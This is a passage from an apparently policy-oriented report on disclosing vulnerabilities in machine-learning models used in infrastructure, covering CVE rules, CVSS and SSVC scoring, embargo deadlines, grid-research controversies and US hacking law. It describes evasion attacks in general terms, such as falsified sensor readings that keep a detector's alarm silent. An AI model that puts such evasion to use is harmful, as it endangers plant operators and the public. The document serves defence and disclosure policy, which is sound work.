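Retraining is also difficult to check. A supplier can confirm that a buffer overflow is fixed by reading the corrected code, but it has to test a retrained detector by running attacks again, which shows only that those particular attacks now fail. Cylance and CERT/CC disagreed over this in 2019, when Cylance considered its antivirus product fully repaired and CERT/CC did not. A retrained model may also treat ordinary readings differently, so an operator would have to repeat its own tests before installing it, and plants are already slow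 to patch.

CVE Program rule 4.2.8 lets a CNA treat the insecurity that remains after an incomplete fix as a new vulnerability with a new ID, or keep using the old ID. A supplier that retrains its detector every year could therefore close one ID and get another for much the same problem.

### Independently fixable

The number of CVE IDs depends on how many separate fixes there could be. HackerOne, a bug-bounty company, calls a flaw independently fixable if it can be fixed without fixing other bugs. Under rule 4.1.9, CNAs should consider this when deciding whether there is one vulnerability or several, and under rule 4.2.11 they should give each independently fixable vulnerability its own ID. The CVE Program proposed the idea in a draft, *CVE Counting* (2016), to replace counting by type of vulnerability.

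The test is fairly easy to apply to ordinary software. If one fault in a monitoring package exposes its database and another crashes its display, programmers can fix them independently, so each fault gets its own ID.

Suppose a finder reports two ways of misleading the package's detector. Retraining might stop both or only one, and the supplier would not know until it tried. Under Rule 4.2.12, a CNA that is uncertain whether two issues are independently fixable should assign a single ID. A detector would then probably have one ID for evasion, however many papers describe ways to evade it, and an operator could not tell from the ID which attacks the latest version resists.

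By contrast, a CNA that is unsure whether two products share vulnerable code should assign them separate IDs. So a detector with ten known attacks might get one ID, while ten retrained copies vulnerable to the same attack might get ten. Spring and colleagues raised another difficulty. If only a change to the training algorithm would fix the problem, the models can't be fixed individually, and by that reasoning they should all share the algorithm's ID.

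### IDs that stay open

Under rule 4.2.7, CNAs should assign an ID whether or not a fix is available. This is sensible for ordinary flaws, since operators can protect themselves while they wait. The CVE Program also accepts flaws that nobody will ever fix, in products their suppliers no longer support, and CNAs tag those records "unsupported-when-assigned" if they cover no supported product. An operator can replace an abandoned product with a supported one, but replacing a detector won't remove a weakness that every detector on the market has.

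An open ID matters because many organisations treat it as an instruction to patch. Spring and colleagues describe how this happened in the US government. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) includes only flaws that have a CVE ID, and NIST, which runs it, also writes the security standards for civilian agencies. When a regulation requires agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean "in the NVD". Commercial scanners have a similar effect, because they look up each product's version and list the IDs that apply. Federal patching priorities have changed since 2020, but a company's own policy may still set a deadline for every ID.

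If a utility has such a policy and its anomaly detector receives a vulnerability ID, its security team can miss the deadline, request an exception and keep renewing it, or remove the detector. Removing it could be the worst choice, because a detector that a skilled intruder can fool may still notice a failing pump.

Spring and colleagues thought that nothing might happen, because scanners would not recognise which products contained the vulnerable algorithm or model. They also saw a better possible outcome, in which owners realise they have more vulnerable systems than they thought and reconsider whether they need those systems or how they protect them. That would require a patching policy that lets a team close an item by recording a mitigation.

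### What an operator can do instead

An operator can change what surrounds a model without changing the model itself. Spring and colleagues list the places to do this: the environment, the sensor, the software before the model, the software after it, and a separate monitor that runs alongside it.

Restricting who can alter the inputs is probably the most useful measure for the pumping station, and it is ordinary security work. If only the station's own instruments can write to the detector's input data, an outsider has to break into something else before changing it. A demand forecaster is harder to protect this way because some of its inputs, such as weather forecasts, come from outside the company.

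Physical measurements provide another check. The level in a tank must roughly agree with the water flowing in and out, so someone who falsifies the level has to falsify the flow too. The check is stronger if one of the instruments is on a separate network, or if a worker reads a gauge by hand now and then.

Finally, a person can make the decision. An engineer who sees a strange demand forecast can compare it with demand on the same day last week before scheduling generators. This only works if the engineer has information besides the model's output and enough time to use it.

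These are all mitigations, because the model is still as easy to mislead as before. CERT/CC regards mitigation as temporary, but for models it may have to be permanent.

### How CVSS produces a score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns an analyst's answers to a fixed set of questions into a number from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports incident response teams, owns CVSS and has released version 4.0. Research and vulnerability databases had not fully adopted that version by July 2026, according to *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), so the examples here use version 3.1.

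The main result is the base score, which is supposed to describe the vulnerability itself, wherever the product is installed. It depends on the answers to eight questions. Four cover how easy the attack is: where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether another person must do something for it to work. Three cover how much the attack harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. The last, called scope, is whether the harm spreads beyond the security boundary of the vulnerable component.

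Spring and colleagues tried these questions on VU#425163. They reasoned that an attacker could act over a network, automate the attack, and need neither a login nor anyone's help. A misled model can change the behaviour of the car or robot that contains it, so the scope changes. Integrity suffers because the output is wrong, and availability because a misled car could crash. For comparison, take a demand-forecasting tool that runs on a restricted network and whose output staff check before using it:

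| Question | VU#425163 | Weight | Forecasting tool | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack vector (AV) | Network | 0.85 | Local | 0.55 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low | 0.77 | High | 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None | 0.85 | High | 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | None | 0.85 | Required | 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Changed | – | Unchanged | – |
| Confidentiality (C) | None | 0 | None | 0 |
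| Integrity (I) | High | 0.56 | Low | 0.22 |
| Availability (A) | High | 0.56 | None | 0 |

Analysts write these answers as a string, here AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:C/C:N/I:H/A:H for VU#425163 and AV:L/AC:H/PR:H/UI:R/S:U/C:N/I:L/A:N for the tool. The formulas in FIRST's specification then combine the weights:

- Combined harm = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
- Impact = 6.42 × combined harm if the scope is unchanged, or 7.52 × (combined harm − 0.029) − 3.25 × (combined harm − 0.02)¹⁵ if it changes
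- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Base score = impact + exploitability, multiplied by 1.08 if the scope changes, with a maximum of 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

For VU#425163, the combined harm is 1 − 1 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.806, which gives an impact of 5.76. Adding the exploitability of 3.89 and multiplying by 1.08 gives 10.42, which is capped at the maximum score of 10.0.

For the forecasting tool, the combined harm is 0.22 and the impact is 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.44 × 0.27 × 0.62 = 0.33. The total is 1.75, which rounds up to 1.8. FIRST rates scores from 0.1 to 3.9 as low and scores of 9.0 or higher as critical.

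### What the spread means

Spring and colleagues thought their own score of 10.0 was probably unreasonable, or at least out of step with the scores of other vulnerabilities, and they suspected that CVSS was at fault. A base score reflects the "reasonable worst case", and it is hard to say what is reasonable for an algorithm that people use in everything from spam filters to cars. If the worst case did not include a car crash, the availability impact would be "none" and the score would fall to 8.6. The researchers expected most trained models to score above 9.0 for the same reason, which would flood the people who sort reports with supposedly critical cases.

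The published note shows a score of 0 because CERT/CC left every answer blank, so the score doesn't mean the weakness is harmless. A person can see the blanks, but a program that reads only the score would rank one of the most widespread weaknesses in machine learning last.

The 1.8 is also flawed because it combines the risk from the tool with the protections at the site where it runs. FIRST wants analysts to leave defences specific to one site, such as access lists, out of the base score and put them in a separate environmental score. A supplier rating the same tool would have to consider customers with neither a restricted network nor careful staff. If an attacker could reach the tool over a network without a login or any special effort, and the effect on integrity were still low, the base score would be 5.3. The utility could then use its own answers to lower the score to 1.8 for its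 site.

Even that local score leaves out much of what an infrastructure operator cares about. If the utility chooses the strongest setting, declaring that a loss of integrity would be catastrophic, the score rises only from 1.8 to 2.5. FIRST lists threats to life or property among the factors outside CVSS, which organisations should weigh for themselves. According to SecurityWeek, specialists in industrial systems had complained for years that scores were misleading. In response, CVSS 3.1 let industries add their own measures, such as safety.

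A fix also makes little difference to a flaw's CVSS score. An optional adjustment multiplies the score by 0.95 if the supplier has released an official fix and by 1 if there is no remedy, so a fix would reduce a 10.0 to 9.5.

The decimals in a CVSS score suggest more precision than the method has. FIRST explains that its committee sorted real vulnerabilities into severity groups and adjusted the formula until the results roughly matched those groups, accepting errors of up to half a point. A CVSS score is closer to a ranking by experts than to a measurement. The experts ranked software flaws, so there is little reason to expect the formula to rank errors in models equally well.

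### Deciding without a score

Spring and colleagues preferred Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which they thought would adapt more easily to machine learning. Spring was the lead author of SSVC, so the recommendation is not independent.

SSVC replaces the number with a decision tree. An operator answers a few questions, such as whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how exposed the system is, and how a successful attack would affect safety and the organisation's work. The answers lead to a decision: defer, wait for the next scheduled maintenance, act sooner, or act immediately. Suppliers and coordinators have their own trees, because a supplier decides whether to write a patch and an operator decides whether to install it.

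This suits models better in one important respect, since the same flaw can lead to different decisions at different plants. An operator could reasonably defer the fix where an engineer checks the detector's output, but might have to act before the next outage where the detector can stop the pumps by itself. The question about exploitation helps less. Academics have demonstrated attacks on most kinds of model, so the answer would nearly always be that a demonstration exists but no real attacks are known.

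In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) tested CVSS, SSVC and two other schemes on 56 published attacks against language models, eight from each of seven types. The scores barely varied between attacks, though schemes with broader questions separated them somewhat better than schemes with fixed sets of answers. They concluded that existing schemes are a poor fit for these attacks.

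Three language models did the scoring, and the researchers averaged their answers and reviewed the reasoning. As a check, they had the models score nine ordinary CVEs that people had already rated. The models matched every CVSS answer for seven of the nine, but they matched every SSVC answer for only one. The CVSS result may overstate the models' ability, because they could have seen the published ratings in training.

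The test was not very fair to SSVC either, because the researchers rated attacks in general rather than at a particular organisation. Their version had no question about how exposed a system is, which is much of what an operator would contribute. Still, the low agreement suggests that SSVC's answers depend heavily on who gives them.

### Scoring schemes for AI

Several groups have proposed new ways to rate the danger. *FRAME* (2025), a method for assessing the risk of attacks on machine learning, argues that conventional frameworks overlook the vulnerabilities that models introduce. *CORTEX* (2025) makes a similar criticism of CVSS and cites research on how vulnerabilities in AI systems change as the systems drift. A base score is supposed to stay constant over time, so it is hard to apply to a model that the supplier retrains every few months.

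The most developed proposal seems to be the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) from OWASP, a group known for its lists of security risks in web applications. OWASP released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026, according to *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026). An analyst starts with a CVSS 4.0 score, rates the system on ten factors that could amplify the risk, and adjusts the result for the level of threat and any mitigations.

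AIVSS is for AI agents, which OWASP describes as systems that pursue goals, plan, and act through external tools. One of OWASP's ten main risks is agents interacting insecurely with critical systems. AIVSS would cover an agent that schedules maintenance but not a detector that only raises an alarm, so it is of little use for most of the models in plants today.

So far OWASP has applied the scheme to its own ten risks and surveyed its contributors about how to rank them. This shows that people can use the scheme, but not that two analysts would give the same flaw the same score, or that higher scores correspond to more harm. OWASP also warns of a statistical weakness in its method, which does arithmetic on ratings that only put things in order. CVSS has the same weakness. There seems to be no published test of any of these schemes on an industrial detector or forecaster.

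### When an error is a rate

One crash can show that a buffer overflow exists. But Cattell and colleagues argue that reports about models need to meet a statistical threshold, because everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. Telling a company that its spam filter missed one email is of little use, and even thousands of missed emails may not justify a change.

Suppose a supplier says that its detector misses 5% of anomalies, and a finder shows that it missed three out of 20. At a 5% miss rate, one miss is expected, but three or more would happen by chance about 8% of the time, so the supplier could reasonably dismiss the report. Six or more misses would happen by chance only about once in 3,000 tries, and the supplier should take that result seriously.

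This calculation assumes that the finder's 20 anomalies resemble those on which the supplier based its figure. An attacker's inputs never do, because the attacker chooses the ones most likely to work. A supplier could dismiss almost any report of evasion by saying that the finder had picked hard cases. Cattell and colleagues worry about this and about the reverse, in which a report looks damning but describes errors within the normal range.

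A better approach is to measure the method of attack. Cattell and colleagues say that a report about a spam filter is valuable when it describes an easy way to get around the filter. The finder could run the same 20 anomalies through the detector twice, first unaltered and then altered. If the detector misses one the first time and 17 the second, the difference is clear without a statistical test. In the Cylance case, CERT/CC and the company gave different figures for how often the bypass worked, but both were far too high for an antivirus program.

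The same comparison works for a forecasting model, which is never exactly right. The finder would have to show that altered inputs move the forecast by more than its usual error, or that they push it consistently in one direction. A small consistent error could cost a utility more than a large random one, because random errors partly cancel out.

The threshold should also depend on the consequences. Cattell and colleagues describe a range from mistakes that matter only in huge numbers to incidents that are unacceptable even once. A false alarm about a worn bearing is closer to the first kind. A model that reports a normal level while a chemical tank overflows is the second kind, and a supplier should not ask for 20 examples of it.

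All of this requires a figure for normal performance, which a finder testing a proprietary detector may not have. Cattell and colleagues want developers to extend their model cards with a detailed account of what the model is for, including its expected performance, and where its limits lie. A utility could ask for the same information when buying a monitoring package, since it has more influence over the supplier then than a finder is likely to have later.

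## Advance notice, delay and withheld detail

A detector that is open to evasion may never get a full patch, so the case for delaying publication depends on what else people can do during the delay.

### The argument for telling someone first

The argument for delaying publication assumes that someone can act on advance notice, that they can reduce the harm before publication, and that the delay prevents more harm than it causes. These assumptions usually hold for a pump controller that accepts unauthenticated commands, but any of them can be false for a flaw in a machine learning model.

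When a vendor supplies the model, someone can nearly always act on a vulnerability report. The supplier of a water company's monitoring package, for example, can test its detector for the reported flaw and knows which customers to warn. If the supplier bought the detector from another company, the warning has to go through both companies. The industrial security company Dragos reports flaws only to the original manufacturer and leaves the manufacturer to warn companies that resell the product under their own names. Under that policy, if five packages contained the same detector, the customers of all five would depend on its maker to pass on the warning.

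For an in-house model, the operator can act alone, and naming it in public would help few other people. For software that suppliers make for government use, CISA and its partners similarly recommend disclosure programmes that don't publish vulnerabilities. The researcher can still describe the method without naming the operator.

A researcher who has tested an attack only on a benchmark doesn't know who is affected. Suppliers of similar detectors are probably the most useful people to tell, because they can check whether the attack works on theirs. The study of AI email assistants showed that writing to dozens of suppliers is feasible.

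Operators normally hear of a flaw on the day of publication, so a delay protects them only if the supplier uses it to prepare a response. Retraining a detector might take months and still not stop the attack. In a week or two, the supplier could write advice for operators, such as comparing the tank level with the flow in and out. A finder could reasonably delay publication for the advice and refuse to delay it for the retraining.

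An electricity company with an in-house forecaster can start responding the same day by telling staff to check the forecasts. When a vulnerability has been found on a benchmark, delaying publication gives suppliers time to check whether their own systems are affected. A few weeks may be enough for those that employ someone who can repeat a machine-learning experiment.

Delay also has drawbacks. CISA and its partners warn that a long embargo may not reduce risk, because attackers can discover the same flaw independently, and that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak. Both problems are worse for machine learning models. General attack methods have been in the literature for years, so an attacker may not need the new paper, and a researcher who notifies a dozen suppliers has created a large embargo.

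The benefit of delaying publication depends on how much the paper would help an attacker. If it shows that a named version of a package misses falsified readings, an attacker learns which product to target, and the finder should probably wait until customers have some advice. If it shows that one more detector trained on SWaT recordings is easy to fool, waiting does little good. Giving notice doesn't have to delay publication. Conferences take months to review a paper, so a group could write to suppliers when it submits, which would take only a few emails unless the group had planned to post the paper online straight away and would have to hold it back.

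### Whom to tell when there is no supplier

A researcher who can't identify a supplier could contact the equipment's operator. WaterISAC suggests that utilities with public web services adapt CISA's 2026 guidance so that they can receive good-faith reports about their own systems. The suggestion is aimed at websites, but an address set up for those reports could also take reports about control rooms.

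A researcher could contact WaterISAC, which passes security information to water utilities. One message could reach far more utilities than the researcher could find alone. The message would need to explain what a utility should check, because most readers could not repeat the experiment.

CISA accepts reports about industrial products, and finders can submit them anonymously, according to AFCEA. CISA considers coordinators like itself well placed to handle complex cases with many parties. An attack that might affect several suppliers' detectors is such a case, but CISA's procedure assumes an affected product. ICS-CERT used to issue alerts, separate from its advisories, about vulnerabilities published without coordination, as Chemical Facility Security News described in 2016. Those alerts relied on the supplier's validation, so a paper about a university's own detector would probably not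 have led to one.

CERT/CC may be the best fit for a benchmark finding, because it can warn people before anyone knows exactly which products are affected. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, staff share information before publication with trusted parties who can contribute to a solution. These often include suppliers whose products are not vulnerable, and can include critical infrastructure sites that it believes are at risk.

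CERT/CC may turn away a valid report because the severity is low or its staff are short of time. If it accepts the report, it decides when to publish its own notice, but the researcher remains free to publish at any time and so loses little by submitting one.

Other potentially affected suppliers may come forward after an advisory appears, as CISA notes in its *Patch Factory* diagram. This could also happen after an academic paper, but only if suppliers read it.

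### Deadlines and suppliers who do not answer

In 2012, ICS-CERT adopted a rule that let it publish vulnerabilities in industrial products 45 days after first contacting the supplier, with or without a patch, if the supplier did not respond or would not agree to a reasonable schedule. Peterson (2012), in *SCADA Vulnerabilities*, had criticised the team for letting suppliers decide when to publish, and welcomed the change. Peterson also thought the team should still wait in many cases, for example when nobody was exploiting the flaw, operators had no good workaround, and the supplier was working hard on a fix. The rule was still in place in 2016.

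CISA's 2026 guide for suppliers does not set a specific period. A supplier can choose a fixed period, a minimum or maximum, or a starting point for negotiation.

Other organisations do commit to numbers. The longest here is in Nozomi Networks' *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, from another industrial security company. The times run from the first report or attempt at contact:

| Organisation | Time to reply | Time to publication | If the supplier does not answer |
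| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICS-CERT (2012 rule) | Not fixed | Negotiable | May publish after 45 days |
| CERT/CC | Not fixed | 45 days, negotiable | Tries to warn companies that use the product, reminds the supplier, then publishes |
| Dragos | 28 days | 90 days, rarely extended | Moves to publication after 28 days |
| Nozomi Networks | 30 days, with a plan by day 90 | 180 days, exceptionally extended | Publishes an advisory with limited detail after 180 days |

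VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, revised in March 2026, gives suppliers 120 days. The range of deadlines, from 45 to 180 days, suggests that nobody has worked out an ideal period. CERT/CC, which chose 45 days, thinks this is already hard for a large organisation to meet and that a shorter deadline wouldn't help.

CERT/CC will publish sooner if attackers are using a flaw, and later if the fix requires a hard change, such as rewriting a standard. Changing how a whole industry trains its models would be at least as hard, so an attack on a common training method might qualify for a long extension. But an extension only makes sense if someone is working on a fix, and there may be nobody working on one for evasion attacks.

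All of these deadlines depend on the finder having a supplier to contact. A researcher with a benchmark finding has no supplier to notify, so no deadline starts and the researcher would have to choose a disclosure date alone.

A supplier may respond to a report by denying that a vulnerability exists, which CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* lists among the reasons to publish early. The supplier of an anomaly detector could say in good faith that a missed anomaly isn't a vulnerability, since the CVE Program's rules tend to support that view. A finder might mistake this for bad faith and publish at once, although the two sides disagree only about a definition. CERT/CC posts a supplier's objections with its own notice, which is a better way to handle such a dispute because operators can read both.

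### The case against waiting

Critics of advance notice point out that operators are the people in danger and the last to hear. A researcher at the security company IOActive (2012) challenged industrial suppliers to describe a single situation that would justify hiding a flaw from their own customers. The researcher also complained that responsible disclosure restrains only the good guys. Other people's silence does not hinder an attacker who already knows about a flaw.

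This objection is stronger for models than for ordinary software. If no patch is coming, the operator's own precautions are the only defence, and an operator who hasn't heard about the problem won't take them. In their Stanford working paper *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, Dempsey and Grotto say that too many organisations adopt machine learning while "oblivious" to its vulnerabilities, and that disclosure can make them more aware. An openly published paper reaches anyone who looks for it, including small utilities that no researcher would have thought to contact.

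Secrecy also protects poor products. If suppliers don't have to disclose vulnerabilities, a water company choosing between two monitoring packages can't tell which detector is easier to mislead, so a supplier can skip testing without losing customers to one that paid for it. CERT/CC accepts part of this argument. In its experience, finders who see no responsible disclosure often feel they have to go public to force suppliers to act. It recommends giving suppliers a chance to respond first, but where a supplier's past behaviour makes that infeasible, it still sees a benefit in the public knowing.

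Some suppliers voluntarily tell customers about flaws. Peterson reported that Emerson, after a government-sponsored assessment found flaws in one of its wireless products, wrote new firmware, presented the findings to users and urged them to upgrade. In 2012, a group of industrial suppliers agreed that they should disclose exceptionally dangerous flaws they found themselves, even if no fix was available. Peterson said such self-reporting was still rare.

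Some customers can pay to hear about flaws earlier. Nozomi Networks sends subscribers a general description of a flaw, suggested mitigations and ways to detect attacks while the supplier is still working on a fix. Subscribers must agree not to share this information. VulnCheck may also give its customers details early. Telling users before the public is therefore practical, but a utility that can't afford a subscription gets the warning later.

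### CSET's proposal

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, has argued that disclosure for machine learning should inform users as well as suppliers. It applied existing disclosure policies to typical machine-learning vulnerabilities and found four differences from ordinary software:

- Patches often close only part of the hole, and they can be expensive or make the model perform worse.
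- Many systems are inherently vulnerable, much like old software that its supplier no longer supports.
- A model that adapts to its user may have a vulnerability that no other copy has.
- Working attacks tend to be brittle and often fail, so they are more useful as warnings than dangerous as threats.

CSET concluded that users and their security teams would have to do more of the protective work, so disclosures should focus more on mitigations and less on patches. It also wanted finders to provide more working demonstrations of attacks. Defenders can often tell whether ordinary software is vulnerable without attacking it, but if a model has adapted to one site, trying the attack may be the only way to tell.

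The first part of the proposal suits the vendor model, since the customers would have to carry out most of the mitigations anyway. It changes nothing for an in-house model, whose user and supplier are the same company. It is hardest to apply to a benchmark finding. A utility that reads about a weakness in a type of detector needs to know whether its package contains that type, and only the supplier can tell it. Spring and colleagues expected some suppliers to resist this kind of tracking because they consider their choice of algorithm intellectual property. Telling users therefore works best when suppliers are told too, and CSET doesn't suggest leaving them out.

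### Why slow patching matters

The usual objection to open publication is that infrastructure can't be patched quickly. CERT/CC notes that updating industrial control systems and similar devices often involves visiting them in person, and that many can't be updated at all. A plant may need a year to respond to a paper that attackers can start working from the day it appears.

Suppose that every plant stops for maintenance once a year, that the stops are spread evenly over the calendar, and that the supplier has a patch ready on the first day of the embargo. About 12% of plants would have had a chance to install it after 45 days, 25% after 90 days, and 49% after 180 days. In practice, the supplier often needs most of the embargo to write the patch, so many plants would be exposed for months after publication whatever the deadline.

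But a longer embargo would not solve the problem. To cover every plant, the finder would have to wait at least a year, and every customer would have to know about the flaw in order to install the patch. An embargo that long, shared with that many people, is likely to leak. A supplier could try to avoid this by releasing the patch without saying what it is for, but CISA and its partners advise against such silent fixes because far fewer customers install an update when they aren't told why it matters. A supplier that shipped a retrained detector as a routine update would have the same difficulty.

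Slow patching is a better reason to publish mitigations early than to keep quiet, because an operator that has to wait ten months for an outage to install a patch can still have someone read a gauge by hand tomorrow. The argument for silence is strongest when operators have no useful precaution to take and the published details would make an attack easier. Even then, the finder could publish a warning without the details.

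### How much detail to publish

Industrial security companies already separate the warning from the details. Dragos says it never shares enough detail to turn a flaw into a weapon and never gives exploit code to outsiders. Nozomi Networks leaves out most technical details when a supplier has refused to act. CERT/CC made the same distinction when it adopted its 45-day rule in October 2000. According to Government Technology, CERT/CC promised to publish vulnerabilities with or without a patch but said it would still not publish exploits.

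CSET, by contrast, asks for working demonstrations, but its reasons are hard to reconcile in an industrial setting. If attacks on models are brittle, publishing one does little harm, but an operator also learns little when it fails against the plant's own detector, because a slightly different attack might succeed. CSET notes that existing demonstrations tend to ignore practical obstacles such as getting access, noisy data and redundant sensors. A demonstration that dealt with all of these would be much more useful to an operator, and also to an intruder.

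For infrastructure, it seems better to publish the findings but share the working demonstration privately. The public paper could give the type of model, the test setting, how much worse the model performed and what operators should check. The finder could give the demonstration to suppliers, or to operators willing to run it on a copy of their model away from the plant. The researchers who studied solar inverters on Oahu plan a similar approach, giving their real grid model only to vetted researchers.

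When code is shared only with vetted researchers, other scientists can't fully check the results, and whoever decides who counts as vetted may exclude capable people at poorer universities. Keeping code private also adds little security when a group has applied a well-known technique to a public dataset, because a competent attacker could rebuild the code from a description of the method.

### Disputes over grid research

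Researchers and governments have argued about publishing work on the power grid since before machine learning became common there. In 2009 Jian-Wei Wang and a colleague at Dalian University of Technology in China published a paper that used public data to study cascading failures, in which one outage triggers others, in the western US grid. According to IT World Canada's *Chinese researcher details vulnerability of West Coast power grid*, hardly anyone noticed the paper until *New Scientist* wrote about it months later. A spokesman for the US Department of Homeland Security then said the department had not reviewed the research but was "very interested in the findings".

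The following March, the military strategist Larry Wortzel told a US House committee that Chinese researchers had published a paper on how to attack the American grid. One committee member, Ed Royce, reacted particularly strongly, according to China Digital Times (*Paper in China Sets Off Alarms in U.S*, 2010). Markoff and Barboza reported in the New York Times (*Military Academic Paper in China Sets Off Alarms in U.S*, 2010) that Wang was surprised to learn of this. He said he wanted to make networks safer and that "attack" was simply the usual word in his field. American scientists who read the paper agreed that it was a conventional technical exercise and that nobody could use it to take down a grid.

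The dispute was more about motive than notice. The paper resembled a benchmark finding because it came from a calculation on public data. Academics who write about misleading models use the same vocabulary, so they could be misunderstood in the same way. A letter to the department before publication might have helped if it had reached an engineer, since the people most alarmed by the paper were not the ones best able to judge it.

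The second dispute began when the US government held back a report written for the public. *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012) came from a National Research Council committee that the Department of Homeland Security had commissioned to study how to protect the grid. The committee finished the report in autumn 2007, having deliberately described some vulnerabilities vaguely to avoid giving terrorists a "cookbook".

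In August 2008 the department nevertheless classified the whole report. The Council believed the report contained no restricted information and asked for the guidance behind the decision, but did not receive it. It formally requested a new review in August 2010, and two years later the department cleared all but several pages. The Council published the report in November 2012, five years after the committee had finished. FAS's *Academy Report on Electric Grid Withheld for Five Years* (2012) called the length of the delay amazing.

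The department had reason to be careful with a report on attacking the grid, but the delay kept the report from many of the people who could use it. Private companies own more than 90% of the American grid, and the report's foreword names utilities and state governments among its likely readers. In the meantime, the work did help the department plan research on a replacement transformer that crews could install quickly. The five-year delay was about 40 times as long as CERT/CC's disclosure deadline, and since only a few pages stayed classified, the department could probably have released the rest much earlier. The comparison is imperfect, because the committee was reporting on a whole system that no single supplier could have fixed. The same is true of many findings about models, and a researcher who agrees to an embargo with no end date risks a similar delay.

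In 2014 the same department made the opposite mistake. That May, according to Threatpost, the staff of MuckRock, a service that files requests for public records, asked for documents about Operation Aurora, a series of attacks on Google and other companies. The department confused these attacks with Aurora, an unrelated experiment it had sponsored at Idaho National Laboratory in 2007, in which researchers destroyed a diesel generator through a cyberattack. It sent 840 pages about the experiment, which MuckRock posted online.

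Critics objected to both the secrecy and the release, but for different reasons. According to Computerworld's *New docs show DHS was more worried about critical infrastructure flaw* (2014), the documents suggested that officials had been considerably more worried in 2007 than they had let on, which operators would presumably have wanted to know at the time. SecurityWeek's *DHS Mistakenly Releases 840-pages of Critical Infrastructure Documents Via Mishandled FOIA Request* reported that some pages identified potentially vulnerable points in American infrastructure. A critic in Control Global's *Aurora and DHS* conceded that most of the pages were of little interest, "but unfortunately not all".

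The department kept its officials' level of concern and the list of vulnerable points in the same files, so it lost control of both secrets at once. When reporting to a government agency that a model can be misled, a researcher can reduce that risk by putting the general finding in one document and anything that identifies a plant in another.

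## What the law allows researchers and requires of suppliers

The deadlines that CERT/CC and the industrial security companies set are voluntary, but newer laws on products, AI and infrastructure require suppliers to report some flaws and incidents to governments. Anti-hacking and copyright laws limit how researchers can test a model. None of these laws adopts the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability, so a flaw that lets someone mislead a model can have legal consequences even without a CVE ID.

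### Good-faith security research

American prosecutors and copyright officials share a definition of good-faith security research. The Register of Copyrights, who runs the U.S. Copyright Office, recommended it in 2021, and the US Department of Justice adopted it in May 2022. According to the Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a chapter of its manual for prosecutors, the researcher must:

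- access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability
- work in a way designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public
- use the results primarily to make that class of device or service, or the people who use it, safer or more secure

Someone who looks for flaws in order to extort the owner is not acting in good faith.

The definition does not require the researcher to notify the supplier, so a group that publishes without warning can meet it if the publication mainly serves security. Some European laws are stricter about notification.

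It is less clear which tests of a model count as looking for a "security flaw or vulnerability". A researcher who alters tank readings to see whether a detector raises the alarm is looking for one in the ordinary sense of the phrase, even if a CNA would later refuse to assign an ID. A researcher who checks whether a utility's forecasting model underestimates demand in poorer districts is looking for bias rather than a security flaw. HackerOne (2025) argued that the Justice Department's policy doesn't explicitly cover AI testing for non-security harms, and that people who do it still face legal risk.

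### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main US federal law against hacking. It forbids people to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding the access they have. It covers practically any computer connected to the internet, and victims can sue under it as well as complain to the police.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in June 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that Van Buren, a police sergeant, had searched a database for licence plate information for personal profit, although his department allowed him to use it only for police work. The Court ruled six to three that this did not violate the CFAA, because a person exceeds authorised access by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits, not by opening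 permitted files for a bad reason. Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". But in footnote eight the Court declined to decide whether contracts and policies can count as gates, or only technical barriers.

Many attacks on models use access the attacker is allowed to have. Suppose a supplier offers a model for predicting pump failure as an online service, and a paying customer submits unusual readings to see when it fails. The customer is entitled to submit readings, and after *Van Buren* the purpose shouldn't matter. If the supplier's terms forbid such testing, liability depends on how courts read footnote eight of the opinion. The Congressional Research Service thinks much of the opinion points against liability for breaking terms of service, but that some ambiguity remains.

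A separate part of the CFAA makes it a crime to knowingly send information or commands to a computer and so intentionally cause damage without authorisation, even if the sender never enters an off-limits part of the computer. Damage includes impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. Someone who fed false readings to a working plant's detector to silence its alarms could plausibly be committing this offence, although no court seems to have ruled on such a case.

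### What the charging policy protects

Under the 2022 policy, federal prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant intended and carried out good-faith security research. When it announced the policy, the Department of Justice also said that breaking a website's terms of service, such as by embellishing an online dating profile, is not enough for federal charges. A supplier can still withdraw permission by sending a clear written demand to stop. Once the researcher has received and understood it, the Department will treat any further access as unauthorised.

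Researchers can't rely on the Justice Department's CFAA charging policy in court, because it is guidance for government lawyers and creates no enforceable right. A later administration could rewrite it without Congress. It doesn't bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer crime laws. It also has no effect on civil suits under the CFAA, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out, so a supplier that disliked a paper could still sue.

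Researchers who test infrastructure without authorisation are also more likely to be prosecuted, because prosecutors weigh how sensitive the affected system is and whether the access raises concerns about critical infrastructure or public safety. The same test would therefore look more serious at a water works than at an online shop.

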